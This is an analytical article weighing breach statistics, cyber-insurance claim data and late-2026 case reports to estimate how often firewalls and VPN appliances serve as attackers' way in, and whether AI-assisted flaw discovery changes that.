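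Most of the flaws that attackers use aren't zero-days. The KEV catalogue had 1,526 entries by February 2026, and one of Verizon's research partners detected exploitation of 991 of them in the preceding 12 months. Nearly half of the 991 were attacked almost constantly, on 96% of days on average, and four-fifths of that group had entered the public register of vulnerabilities before 2024. The new flaws that AI finds add to old ones that still work, so attackers content with easy victims may not need AI to find more.

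Rapid7 reports much faster growth than Google does. Of the serious vulnerabilities published in 2025, it counted 146 with confirmed exploitation that year, up from 71 in 2024 and 7 in 2022. The 2022 figure is hard to believe, because Google tracked at least 60 zero-days that year. Rapid7 leaves out flaws with a severity score below 7 out of 10, but that rule can hardly remove nine-tenths of the zero-days. Much of the twentyfold growth since 2022 probably comes from better record-keeping. The doubling from 2024 to 2025 may be more reliable, but it covers all software, not just security products.

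### Why the counts disagree

The reports cover different kinds of victims. In Verizon's data, 38% of breaches in manufacturing began with an exploited flaw, compared with 20% in healthcare, so a security firm with many manufacturing clients will see more exploitation than one that works for hospitals. Mandiant's largest group of clients in 2025 was the high-tech sector, which interests spies as well as thieves. Sophos asked only about ransomware. Rapid7's customers include companies that pay it to find their missing patches, which may be one reason it sees fewer break-ins through exploits and more through passwords than Mandiant does.

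The categories also leave out some information that a buyer of security products would want. If an attacker steals an employee's password and logs in through the VPN gateway, most of these sources record a password case. Mandiant's "stolen credentials" category typically includes any incident in which the first sign is a login with a valid account. If the attacker had taken that password from a compromised gateway months earlier, the statistics would not show the original flaw. The categories also don't identify security products inside the network, because a hacked management server is likely to count as a server and a hacked endpoint agent as a user device.

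Many ransomware gangs buy their way in. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting arm (Kutscher, 2026), reports that 30% of ransomware intrusions began with access that another attacker had already gained, twice the share in 2024. That figure doesn't show how the first attacker got in. Advertisements by criminals who sell access provide some evidence, but counts of these also disagree. VPN connections made up 44% of the connection types in 876 offers from four years that Verizon examined, but only 12.8% of the access that Rapid7 saw on underground forums.

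Investigators can't trace some intrusions. This is a particular problem on edge devices because most of them cannot run EDR. Kutscher describes espionage groups that installed the BRICKSTORM backdoor on network appliances and stayed for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so the record of the entry is gone by the time anybody notices.

Mandiant's percentages include only investigations with an identified entry point, so they leave out a break-in through an edge device if investigators can't trace it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 intrusions came through edge devices, and that investigators can trace 40% of those and 80% of the rest. They would trace 12 intrusions to edge devices and 56 to other entry points, and would report a share of 18% for edge devices when the true share is 30%. The real difference in tracing rates is unknown, but Mandiant's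 percentages almost certainly understate the share of intrusions that come through edge devices.

Other choices push the numbers up. Verizon's bulk collection favours mass campaigns, which often start with a flaw in an internet-facing system. People who speak publicly about the problem also tend to pick the unit that makes it look worst. According to Eclypsium, JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, told a conference in 2026 that half of the critical vulnerabilities the bank had dealt with in the past year were on perimeter devices. This count of repairs shows that the devices create a lot of urgent work, but a bank that repairs them quickly may have had no break-ins through them.

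### How large the share is

On this evidence, security products are not the main way in for attackers in general. Flaws in edge devices started about 4% of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 report, and network devices of all kinds were involved in 5% of those in the 2026 report. In Sophos's survey, about 14% of ransomware attacks started at firewalls or VPNs, counting attacks that used passwords as well as those that used flaws. Undercounting would have to be severe to change the ranking. If Verizon's contributors had missed as many break-ins through edge-device flaws as they found, the 4% would become about 8%, half of phishing's share in the 2026 data.

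That small share includes routers. Excluding them would lower it, and adding endpoint agents, management servers and scanners would raise it again, but the published categories don't allow even a rough estimate of how much these would add.

However, the share of break-ins through network devices has grown quickly and could grow further. In the 2026 data, if everything else stayed the same, these break-ins would have to more than triple to overtake phishing, at 16%, and grow more than fivefold to overtake flaws in all other software combined. But AI could make break-ins through other software more common too. The ranking also depends on how finely one divides the alternatives, because "all other software" covers thousands of products that nobody attacks as a single target.

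State espionage is the exception. In Verizon's 2025 edition, attackers got in by exploiting flaws in about 70% of espionage breaches. Google found that just over half of the zero-days used by state espionage groups were in edge and security devices. If the same proportion held for all the flaws those groups exploit, such devices would be the entry point in about 35% of espionage breaches, more than the 30% that began without any exploit. This estimate is shaky because it treats a share of flaws as a share of victims and assumes that spies use old flaws and zero-days against the same products. Even so, security and edge devices are plausibly the largest single way into a foreign ministry or a telecoms operator, especially since intrusions on these devices are hard to detect.

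Criminals are a bigger threat to most organisations than state-affiliated attackers are. State-affiliated attackers appeared in close to 15% of the 2026 breaches in which Verizon could classify the outside attacker, and organised criminal groups made up most of the rest. Rapid7 found ransomware in 42% of the incidents it investigated for its managed detection and response (MDR) customers in 2025, and across its whole caseload the most common way in was a valid account without multi-factor authentication. Ransomware groups exploited flaws in Ivanti and Citrix remote-access gateways that year, but also in SharePoint and a Fortra file-transfer product.

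Someone deciding whether to keep a particular appliance also needs to know how many devices are in use, which even a perfect count of break-ins would leave out. In Verizon's data, network devices and user devices each figured in 5% of breaches. If a typical company had 1,000 laptops and five network devices, each network device would have figured in breaches 200 times as often as each laptop. Comparisons between makers have the same gap. Google names Cisco and Fortinet as frequent targets, and both have a great many customers. If a firewall maker has twenty times as many customers as a rival and its products let in ten times as many attackers, it has the better record per customer.

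## Insurance claims and the risk of owning a VPN appliance

Cyber insurers can supply the rates that breach counts lack. They scan customers' internet-facing systems to see which products each customer runs, so they can calculate claim rates for a product's owners and for their other customers. The first rate divided by the second is the relative risk of a claim.

Two American companies, At-Bay and Coalition, publish such figures. At-Bay covers nearly 40,000 US businesses, most of them small or mid-sized. Coalition (2026) draws on data from more than 100,000 policyholders in the US, Canada, the UK, Australia and Germany.

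### Ransomware rates with and without an appliance

At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) separates on-premise VPNs, which customers install and maintain, from cloud VPNs, which a provider runs. TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools could still leave* gives the ratios for three more makers.

| VPN the business runs | Relative risk of ransomware | Comparison group |
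|---|---|---|
| Any on-premise VPN | 3.7 | Cloud VPN or no VPN |
| Cisco or Citrix | 6.8 | No VPN that At-Bay could detect |
| SonicWall | 5.8 | Presumably no VPN detected |
| Palo Alto Networks GlobalProtect | 5.5 | Presumably no VPN detected |
| Fortinet | 5.3 | Presumably no VPN detected |

The claims run from January 2024 to March 2025. TechRadar reports more than 100,000 policy years for that period (a policy year is one customer insured for one year), but 40,000 customers can add up to only about 50,000 policy years in 15 months. According to At-Bay's announcement, the 100,000 policy years cover 2021 to early 2025, so the ratios are probably based on about half as much data as the press coverage suggests.

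All five named makers score well above the 3.7 for on-premise VPNs in general, perhaps because smaller makers have much lower rates. The comparison groups also differ, and if businesses with cloud VPNs have more ransomware than businesses with no VPN, including them lowers the ratio. However, At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* applies the 3.7 only to on-premise VPNs from makers other than Cisco and Citrix.

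A business with no VPN may have no internal network that anyone needs to reach from home, so a company with remote staff can't get the same low risk by going without a VPN. That company has to choose between an appliance and a cloud service, and the published ratios don't compare those two directly.

Coalition's ratio is instead based on whether a VPN's login page is open to the public internet. Policyholders with an exposed page were three to four times as likely to have a cyber incident as those without one, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). For remote desktop software, which lets someone operate an office computer from elsewhere, the ratio was between three and eight. A VPN may well be safer for companies that would otherwise expose remote desktops directly.

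### Where insurance claims begin

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* found that VPNs were the way in for 38% of ransomware claims with a known entry point in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. The previous edition, *The 2025 InsurSec Report*, gave 41% for 2023. Including remote desktop software raises the 2025 figure to 87%, and no ransomware claims that year started with email. These figures are shares of claims, and the 2026 report does not give separate claim rates for companies with and without VPNs.

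Half of the ransomware victims in Sophos's survey, by contrast, blamed some kind of email. Part of the gap may exist because the two sources classify the same attack differently. If an attacker steals a password with a deceptive email and then uses it to log in to the VPN, an insurer looking for the compromised technology could record the VPN, while the victim could blame the email.

Most claims don't involve ransomware. Email accounted for 52% of all At-Bay's 2025 claims that began with an attack, remote access for 24%, and the customer's vendors or clients for 14%. The remote access share is far higher than the 5% of breaches in which Verizon found an affected network device, but it also includes remote desktops.

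Remote-access break-ins cost $433,000 on average, compared with $109,000 for those that began with email. Multiplying each route's share by its average cost puts remote access at roughly half of all losses. It also gives a rough value of 3.6 for k, the cost of an intrusion through the product relative to the average for all other routes combined. Much of that difference comes from the difference in cost between ransomware and payment fraud, though, so the same attacker wouldn't necessarily do 3.6 times as much damage by using the VPN.

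Coalition's data broadly agree with At-Bay's on ransomware. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that 58% of Coalition's ransomware claims in 2024 began at perimeter security appliances, which often combine a firewall and a VPN. The 2025 figure was 59%, but it counts only VPNs, and only cases where investigators confirmed the technology, so the two figures don't show a steady trend.

Among the ransomware cases where Coalition knew how the attackers got in, stolen credentials were the most common method in 2024, at 47%, followed by software exploits. In 2025 exploits led with 38%, and credentials fell to 27%. These percentages cover every technology that attackers used, not just VPNs.

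### Akira and SonicWall

Akira, a gang that has operated since 2023 and supplies other criminals with ransomware for their attacks, accounted for more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025. In earlier years, the largest gang's share rarely exceeded 20% to 25%. At Coalition, Akira's share was 25%.

At-Bay says the campaign began in July 2025. In the second half of the year, Akira claims rose by 364%, which accounted for almost all of a 53% rise in ransomware claims overall. A SonicWall device was present in 86% of the gang's attacks. Many of these attacks went from entry to ransomware within hours or even minutes, when days or weeks are common. At-Bay concludes that the attackers picked victims by looking for the device, with little regard for industry or size. Akira's average demand was $1.2 million, compared with $824,000 for other gangs.

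SC Media links the surge to a SonicWall vulnerability with a 2024 CVE number, so the attackers probably didn't need a newly discovered flaw. In the one Akira case that At-Bay describes in detail, the intruder used stolen VPN credentials and didn't need a flaw at all.

At-Bay gives conflicting figures for SonicWall's share of all ransomware claims. The 2026 report gives one in three, while the accompanying announcement, At-Bay (2026), gives both "1 in 3" and 27%. Yet remote access accounted for 87% of ransomware cases, and SonicWall devices featured in 55% of those remote-access cases, which works out at 48% of the total. The 48% may cover only claims with a known entry point, and the 27% all claims. If so, investigators identified the entry point in little more than half the claims, and the 73% figure for VPNs applies only to those.

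At-Bay found that 60% of Akira's victims in the campaign had a leading endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which is meant to catch an intruder who is already inside. Like the breach counts, this figure lacks a denominator, so it doesn't show how well EDR worked. If 60% of all At-Bay's customers with SonicWall devices had such a product, EDR made no difference to who became a victim. If 90% had one, customers without EDR were six times as likely to become victims as customers with it. Customers whose EDR stopped the attack early may also never have filed a claim, in which case the figure leaves them out.

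Akira fully encrypted the data of 91% of its victims in the third quarter. All the victims who escaped encryption during the campaign had managed detection and response (MDR), with staff watching around the clock, which fits the timing of Akira's attacks: two-thirds came at night or on weekends. In the case At-Bay describes in detail, the intruder began probing the network at 2:10 in the morning, and the MDR team contained the attack within 15 minutes.

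But the finding doesn't show how many victims with MDR had their data encrypted anyway, and it probably rests on very few companies. If At-Bay's customers had ransomware at Coalition's rate of 0.32% a year, they would have made about 130 claims in 2025, about 50 of them for Akira attacks. Only four or five of those victims would have escaped encryption, or perhaps fifteen if At-Bay's rate was three times Coalition's.

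At-Bay also reports that none of its MDR customers filed an Akira claim. On the same estimate, Akira hit about one customer in 800, so a group of a few hundred MDR customers would most likely have had no claims even if the service did nothing. Round-the-clock monitoring may well have protected these customers, and other kinds of studies support EDR and MDR, but the Akira claims can't show how well either works.

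### How much ransomware the appliances could account for

Epidemiologists use the attributable fraction to estimate how many cases of a disease would disappear if people exposed to some hazard had the same risk as everyone else. The same calculation works for VPN appliances. If f is the share of businesses that own one and RR is the relative risk, the attributable fraction is

f × (RR − 1) / (1 + f × (RR − 1)).

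If RR = 3.7 and 30% of businesses own an on-premise VPN, then f × (RR − 1) is 0.3 × 2.7, or 0.81, and the fraction is 0.81 / 1.81, or about 45%.

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 businesses, 70,000 have no VPN appliance and file 2 ransomware claims per 1,000 businesses each year, or 140 in total. The other 30,000 own one and file claims at 3.7 times that rate, or 222 in total. At the lower rate, the owners would have filed only 60, so 162 of the 362 claims are extra, again 45%.

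The attributable fraction depends a good deal on the assumption that 30% of businesses own an appliance. It would be 21% if only 10% owned one and 57% if 50% did. At-Bay's figures suggest that 30% is slightly too low for its customers. Owners file 61% of the claims in the example, so at most 61% could have come through an on-premise VPN, but the actual share for VPNs in 2024 was 66%. If nearly all of those were on-premise devices, at least 34% of customers must have owned one, and the attributable fraction would be 48% or more.

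Even then, the attributable fraction can be well below 66%, the share of ransomware claims that began at a VPN. The calculation assumes that without their appliances the owners would still have suffered ransomware at the lower rate, so some of the attackers would have found another way in. It also covers only ransomware, which made up 21% of Coalition's claims, so an attributable fraction of 45% would be about 9% of all claims.

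### Whether the appliances cause the extra risk

All of this assumes that the appliances cause the higher rate. They may not cause all of it, because the businesses that own them differ from those that don't.

Size is an obvious difference between businesses with and without a VPN appliance, since larger companies are more likely to need one. Larger companies also make claims more often. In At-Bay's data for 2024, businesses with revenue above $100 million had 5.5 times as many ransomware claims per policy as those below $25 million. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that Coalition found a similar gap for all claims in 2025, with a yearly rate of 5.72% for the largest businesses and 1.21% for the smallest.

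To see how much this could matter, take an invented example in which a tenth of customers are large, and 80% of large customers and 20% of small ones own an appliance. Large companies then make up 31% of owners but less than 3% of non-owners. With At-Bay's ratio of 5.5 between large and small companies, owners would have 2.1 times as much ransomware as non-owners even if the appliances were harmless. Dividing the relative risk of 3.7 by 2.1 leaves about 1.8, which lowers the attributable fraction from 45% to 19%.

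TechRadar reports that At-Bay adjusted its analysis for how common each product is. Calculating a rate requires that adjustment, but it doesn't account for differences in size between companies that own a product and those that don't. At-Bay's announcement mentions no adjustment for size or industry.

Poor IT habits are harder to measure. At-Bay's manufacturing customers were 60% more likely than its average customer to run a VPN that At-Bay considered high-risk, and they had about twice the average rate of ransomware claims in 2024. At-Bay notes that manufacturers face little security regulation and often keep old technology. It also suspects that criminals treat an old VPN as a sign of other weaknesses in the network. If so, removing the VPN would make a company less noticeable to attackers without fixing those weaknesses, and the benefit might last only until they found another sign to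 look for.

Coalition's ratio offers a check on this explanation. If exposing a VPN login page tripled the risk of any cyber incident, and 30% of policyholders exposed one, those pages would account for about 38% of all claims. Ransomware made up 21% of claims, and 59% of those attacks came in through VPNs, which is only about 12% of all claims. Other kinds of intrusion could add to that, but email compromise and payment fraud made up 58% of claims, and a hacked VPN is an unlikely cause of most of them. So unless few policyholders expose a login page, much of the higher risk probably comes from the kind of business that exposes one rather than from the page itself.

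At-Bay could test this by comparing email fraud among owners and non-owners of VPN appliances, since an appliance should have little effect on whether someone pays a fake invoice. If owners also suffered twice as much email fraud as non-owners of the same size and industry, that would strongly suggest they were more vulnerable for other reasons. At-Bay's 2025 report associates poor technology choices with losses "from cyber incidents of all types", but treats this as a reason to choose better technology.

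However, differences between businesses can't easily explain the whole factor of 3.7. Investigators traced most of the ransomware claims with a known entry point to the VPN itself, and Akira appears to have targeted one maker's devices. VPN appliances very likely do raise the risk of ransomware for insured businesses, but by a factor of less than 3.7.

### Passwords, campaigns and customers

Even if At-Bay's ratios measured a causal effect, they would not show how much of the risk comes from software flaws, because they combine attacks that exploited a flaw with logins that used a stolen password. A cloud VPN may accept a stolen password too. If Coalition's 38% figure for exploits in 2025 also holds for VPNs, flaws in VPNs started about 22% of its ransomware cases. Doubling those cases would then raise ransomware claims by about 22%.

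Criminals may already have enough flaws to exploit. Chubb, another insurer, reports that the ransomware group Play has used vulnerabilities in Fortinet's firewall software with catalogue numbers from 2018 and 2020. In November 2026, Lauren Winchester, who leads cyber risk services at the insurer Travelers, told Hinton (2026) for *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In* that ransomware crews still find plenty of vulnerable VPNs and can buy access cheaply from other criminals. But Winchester expects AI to help them work faster and hit more companies.

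The ratios for particular makers probably reflect recent attack campaigns as much as product quality. At-Bay (2024) reported that businesses with self-managed Cisco and Citrix VPNs had 11 times the ransomware risk in 2023 of those with a cloud-managed VPN or none. The later figure of 6.8 uses a different comparison group, so the drop may not be a real improvement. SonicWall's 5.8 comes from data ending in March 2025, before the worst of Akira's campaign, although TechRadar attributes it to the surge that summer. Akira was already attacking SonicWall devices when At-Bay published these ratios, so a buyer who switched from Cisco to SonicWall because of them would have moved to the gang's favourite target. The ratio for on-premise VPNs as a group is a better guide because it depends less on which maker attackers favour in a given year.

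Adam Tyra, At-Bay's chief information security officer for customers, says that operating a specific type of appliance was the biggest factor in ransomware risk in 2025, ahead of industry, size and security budget. But the report also shows that large businesses had about 4.5 times as many ransomware claims per policy as small ones that year, which is some reason to doubt that ranking. Tyra's explanation of the earlier ratios is easier to accept. He told The Register, a technology news site, that the products aren't "inherently insecure" but need constant maintenance, which few organisations manage. A company with enough staff to patch its VPN promptly may therefore face much less extra risk than the average owner.

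These results apply mainly to small and mid-sized businesses that buy cyber insurance. They are of little use for judging the risk to ministries or telecoms operators, where spies are a bigger concern and a stealthy intrusion may never lead to a claim. Insurers also affect which businesses are in the sample, since they can refuse a risky applicant or require a customer to fix a problem before providing cover.

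At-Bay and Coalition have something to sell as well. At-Bay offers its own MDR service and recommends round-the-clock monitoring to anyone who keeps an on-premise VPN, and an affiliate of Coalition sells MDR too. SonicWall, which now offers a cloud alternative, tells customers that the most effective way to secure a VPN is "to remove it". But insurers have a strong reason to estimate the relative risk accurately, because they lose money if they charge owners too little and lose customers if they charge too much. What the insurers say about MDR deserves more suspicion, since it promotes a product and rests on few cases.

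For a single business, the extra risk is smaller than the ratios may suggest. With Coalition's ransomware rate of 0.32% a year, a relative risk of 3.7 and 30% ownership, an appliance adds about 0.48 percentage points to the yearly risk, or one extra claim for every 210 owners. At Coalition's average loss of $262,000, the expected extra loss is about $1,250 a year per owner, or a little over $500 if the true relative risk is 1.8. Owners also face a small chance of a ruinous loss, which an average doesn't show, and the figure would be higher for a large company. Still, a small company could easily spend more than that on replacing the appliance, so the ratios alone don't justify replacing it.

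## Case reports of attacks on firewalls and VPN gateways

Insurers' ratios combine break-ins that used a stolen password with those that used a software flaw. Case reports can often separate the two, because investigators have examined the devices or the attackers' files. In October and November 2026, researchers described attacks on gateways and firewalls from Ivanti, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point. All of these attacks relied on software flaws.

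### Ivanti Connect Secure

Connect Secure is a VPN gateway made by Ivanti, whose products many governments use. On 5 October 2026, the security firm Volexity began investigating suspicious activity on a network it monitors for a customer, and traced it to the customer's gateway, which had every patch Ivanti had released. *A Series of Unauthenticated Events* (Adair, 2026) reports that attackers had been exploiting the gateway since 3 October through a chain of zero-days that gave them full control of the device without a login.

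The attackers used their control of the gateway mainly to collect secrets. The gateway stored a login for the customer's central directory of accounts, and the attackers searched the directory for administrator passwords and the keys that unlock encrypted disks. *Feds Issue Ivanti Advisory* (gHale, 2026) reports that CISA's alert also warned of stolen data. The attackers deleted log entries and left no backdoor, so Volexity had to reconstruct the attack from copies of the device's memory and disk.

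Attackers got in through one security product, and a separate monitoring service led to their discovery about two days later. The case therefore counts against the gateway but in favour of monitoring, which Volexity sells.

On 13 October, eight days after the investigation began, Ivanti fixed two of the three flaws under one catalogue number, CVE-2026-104935. CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the update (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of new Ivanti bug being exploited*). On 2 November, *Ivanti Patches Two More Zero-Days Exploited in Connect Secure Attack Chain* (Kovacs, 2026) reported fixes for two more zero-days that the attackers had used, so a full repair took up to four weeks from the start of the investigation. The first update presumably stopped this attack anyway, because it closed the route past the login page.

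Volexity told owners to install the update, which would not protect passwords that attackers had already copied. It also told them to order a forensic investigation of any gateway that showed signs of compromise, such as attempts to reach other machines on the network.

Ivanti said it was working with a "limited number of customers" whose gateways the attackers had exploited. Volexity describes one victim and suspects, with low confidence, that the attackers were criminals rather than spies. The flaw was the sixth in Ivanti products that CISA had added to the KEV catalogue in 2026.

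No known evidence shows that AI helped find these flaws or carry out the attack. But attackers who use an AI model to search for flaws do so on their own computers, which leaves no trace on the victim's gateway. Case reports will therefore tend to miss AI's role in finding flaws unless investigators also obtain the attackers' files.

### PEERSTITCH on Fortinet firewalls

Attackers hid a malicious program called PEERSTITCH in the memory of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls, which can also serve as VPN gateways. Gott and Westfall (2026) described it on 14 October in *Unit 42 Uncovers PEERSTITCH, a Stealthy FortiGate Implant*. They work for Unit 42, the research team of Fortinet's competitor Palo Alto Networks.

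In September 2024, attackers broke into a managed service provider in telecommunications, a company that runs network equipment for its clients as well as for itself. They got in through FortiManager, the management server for FortiGate firewalls, using a flaw that Fortinet disclosed publicly a month later. From that server they took configurations, encrypted passwords and cryptographic keys for more than 500 firewalls.

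IntelFusions' *Hackers turn one FortiManager into keys to 500 firewalls* (2026) notes that Unit 42 confirmed only that clients' configurations and credentials were exposed, not that their networks were breached, so the case should not be counted as 500 break-ins. The attackers did log in to some firewalls through the VPN, using passwords they had cracked. Breach counts could easily record such a case as password theft.

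To install PEERSTITCH, the attackers needed another flaw, in the firewalls' operating system. Using this flaw required administrator rights. *PEERSTITCH Malware Deployed via FortiOS Flaw Bypasses Checks on Tagged VPN Sessions* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Fortinet fixed it in April 2026. The attackers therefore used it before a patch existed, unless they waited about 19 months after breaking in. The article's summary calls the flaw "patched", but this does not necessarily mean that the victim had neglected an update.

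That flaw also has a severity score of only 5.4 out of 10. Rapid7's count of exploited vulnerabilities includes only flaws scored 7 or higher, so it would omit this one. An owner who patches the most severe flaws first would also reach it late. The score is low partly because the attacker must already have administrator rights. The attackers in this case had those rights, and the flaw let them hide on a device where few tools could find them.

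Unit 42 found PEERSTITCH while investigating the wider intrusion. The program keeps no file on the firewall's disk and makes no network connections of its own, so ordinary detection tools are likely to miss it. Fortinet's patches fix both flaws, but if the attackers copied a firewall's configuration, its owner also needs to replace the passwords and keys in that configuration.

The attack took place before AI models were much use for finding flaws like these, and AI has no known role in it. The report is evidence about 2024, although it appeared in the same month as the Ivanti disclosure. Counting such reports by publication date will overstate any surge in 2026.

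### PHP2Shell on Palo Alto Networks and Check Point firewalls

PHP is a programming language that runs on more than 70% of websites by some estimates. Firewall makers also use it, for example to build login pages. PHP2Shell is the nickname for two flaws in PHP itself that can let a stranger run programs on a server.

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the two flaws in 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody could show a practical way to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the security team kept putting off a decision. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported a way to use the flaw for remote code execution. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the cloud security company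 Wiz sent its own report on 24 August. PHP released fixes for both flaws on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

AI clearly helped the defenders. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) attributes the renewed attention to AI code review, and *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. Since a person had already spotted the underlying problem, AI may have helped with that flaw mainly by showing how dangerous it was.

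Three teams reported this flaw within two weeks, whereas Ablon and Bogart estimated that only about 5.7% of flaws are found by someone else within a year. One famous case can't establish a new rate, especially since Calif and OpenAI may have used similar models. Still, it suggests that keeping the flaw secret would probably not have protected anyone for long.

The disclosure went badly because Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and details spread online the day before the release. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to use the flaws as early as 17 October, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *From VPN portal to wiped hypervisor* (2026), an AI-written article that an editor reviewed. Whoever made that attempt may have found the flaws independently or heard about them from someone who already knew.

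Attackers began taking over Palo Alto Networks firewalls on 23 October, two days after PHP's release. The security company Dream discovered the campaign on 25 October when it found the attackers' tools and logs. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) lists victims in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to get full control, then extracted passwords and reached the account directory of an organisation affiliated with the US government.

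Dream withheld the firewall maker's name, but Arghire (2026) identified it as Palo Alto Networks in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*. The targets seem to have been running outdated software, according to *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

This is the only one of these cases with direct signs that the attackers used AI. Dream found Claude Code on their infrastructure, along with an AI platform for attacking computer systems. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) calls the campaign "AI-enabled", which may be too strong because the presence of these tools doesn't show whether AI wrote the exploit, ran the attack or tidied up some scripts. Dream also promotes its own AI research product in the same post, so it has some incentive to emphasize AI's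 role.

Check Point released its fix for the PHP2Shell flaws on 23 October. A week later, attackers used the flaws to enter Check Point gateways through the web portal where remote staff log in. *PHP2Shell Exploited in Destructive Check Point Gateway Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another flaw, in Check Point's own software, gave the attackers full control of the device. Check Point fixed that flaw and disclosed the attacks on 12 November. It says the attackers compromised a couple of dozen gateways, none of which had the October fix.

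The first wave hit Israeli organisations. In at least one case, the attackers moved from the gateway to a server that hosts virtual machines and ran a wiper, a program that destroys data. They left a note refusing to negotiate a ransom, according to IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (2026). One such server can run dozens of an organisation's systems, so wiping it may do far more damage than disabling the gateway. The attackers used the wiper only "in certain cases", according to Jones's *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways* (2026), and the number of wiped servers is not public.

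A second wave, on 2 November, reached organisations in several countries. It showed no sign of destruction, so these intrusions would have been much easier to miss than the wiper. Owners had to install both fixes. They also had to look for backdoors, because one of them can survive in backups, and check for unexpected logins from the gateway to their virtual-machine hosts.

Check Point's researchers found no clear culprit. The backdoor was a modified version of malware from earlier attacks on Ivanti appliances, which other researchers had linked to a Chinese espionage group, but destroying Israeli data doesn't fit that group's usual motives. There is no known sign that the attackers used AI. The reuse shows that attackers can adapt tools built for one maker's devices to another's, so changing brands protects a buyer less than the difference in software might suggest.

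### How far patching would have helped

The table lists the flaws with reasonably clear dates, which leaves out the Palo Alto Networks campaign.

| Flaw | What it gave the attackers | Known use | Fix from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanti, CVE-2026-104935 | Entry | 3 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 |
| FortiManager | Entry | September 2024 | October 2024 |
| FortiGate operating system | A place to hide | September 2024 or later | April 2026 |
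| PHP2Shell on Check Point | Entry | 30 October 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| Check Point's own flaw | Full control | 30 October 2026 | 12 November 2026 |

Patching quickly would have kept the attackers out only in the Check Point case, where owners had one week to do it. The Ivanti customer and the telecommunications provider had no patch for the flaw that let the attackers in. Patching therefore removes only some of the risk, even for an owner who installs every patch immediately.

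A website operator could install PHP's update on 21 October, but a firewall owner had to wait for the maker to build that update into the firewall's software. Check Point took two days, but others were slower. Industrial Cyber Brief, drawing on Eclypsium's tracking of 55 appliance makers, reports that by early November only 15 had fixed every product line they listed as affected. ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall's Worst Bugs Aren't Even Its Vendor's Code* (2026) lists seven makers, including Fortinet and Juniper, whose fixes were still partial or missing on 20 November.

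This result counts against the hope that AI will help defenders first. Defenders found PHP2Shell and had more than two months to prepare, yet attackers still took over about 50 firewalls and gateways within two weeks of PHP's release. Under Rescorla's framework, these break-ins are part of the harm from disclosure. Disclosure may still have been the right choice, because secret attacks might have reached many more devices. But the break-ins show that a vendor's discovery protects customers only once the fix reaches their machines.

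### Attacks from before the surge in AI discovery

Attackers were already breaking in through firewalls and VPN gateways before AI-assisted discovery of flaws took off in 2026. In 2024, state-backed attackers used Ivanti flaws to break into government agencies in the US and Europe. Volexity counted more than 1,700 compromised Ivanti VPN gateways that January, while customers were still waiting for the first patches. CISA had to take two of its own systems offline. Greig notes that Ivanti promised a security overhaul after the attacks.

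In April 2024, Cisco disclosed that state-sponsored attackers had spied on governments by exploiting two zero-days in its ASA firewalls, which many organisations also use as VPN gateways. The company linked new zero-day attacks in 2025 to the same group, and that September CISA ordered US federal agencies to check their devices within days. On some older models, the attackers' changes survived restarts and software updates.

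Severe, repeated attacks on these products therefore don't require AI. The late-2026 cases also don't look larger than the older ones. Their known victims are one telecommunications provider, a limited number of Ivanti customers, 25 servers and a couple of dozen Check Point gateways, far fewer than the 1,700 gateways compromised in January 2024. Early counts often grow as more owners investigate, and a few cases can't establish a trend, but these attacks don't prove that AI has already made the problem worse.

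### From single cases to the risk of owning a device

The cases are good evidence about the severity of break-ins. They show that an intruder on a gateway or its management server can collect administrator passwords, copy the configurations of hundreds of firewalls or destroy servers deeper in the network. They make it believable that k in the expected-loss formula is well above 1 for some break-ins, but they don't give an average.

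Case reports provide much less information about q, the yearly chance of a break-in through the product, because they don't count the devices that escaped. For example, if attackers compromised 25 gateways, they would have reached one in 2,000 organisations if 50,000 had been running the vulnerable portal, but one in 100 if only 2,500 had (both totals are hypothetical). Investigators also tend to publish cases that are new or dramatic, which makes attacks look worse than they typically are. But the PEERSTITCH report came two years after the telecommunications break-in, which suggests that other break-ins remain hidden.

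It is harder still to tell what would have happened to the victims without the device, and the answer probably differs between attacks. The first wave against Check Point gateways was aimed at Israeli organisations. If the gateways had been secure, the attackers might have tried phishing or a vulnerable web server instead, so some of that damage would have occurred anyway. In the second wave, victims in many countries and industries may have had little in common except the gateway, much as Akira's victims had SonicWall devices in common. Those organisations are more likely to have avoided an attack if they had used a different product.

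### Whether any exposed system would be attacked

A firewall maker might reply that attackers go after anything they can reach from the internet, whatever its purpose. There is much truth in this, since the flaws Mandiant saw attackers use most in 2025 were in business applications.

PHP2Shell allows an unusual test of the reply because the same flaws affected both websites and firewalls. Arghire reports that more than 22.6 million exposed PHP installations were potentially affected. By 30 October, attackers had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls, but their attempts on WordPress, the popular software for running websites, had no known success. This fits the reply's prediction that attackers go after whatever they can reach, but security products fared worse than WordPress, the most obvious comparison.

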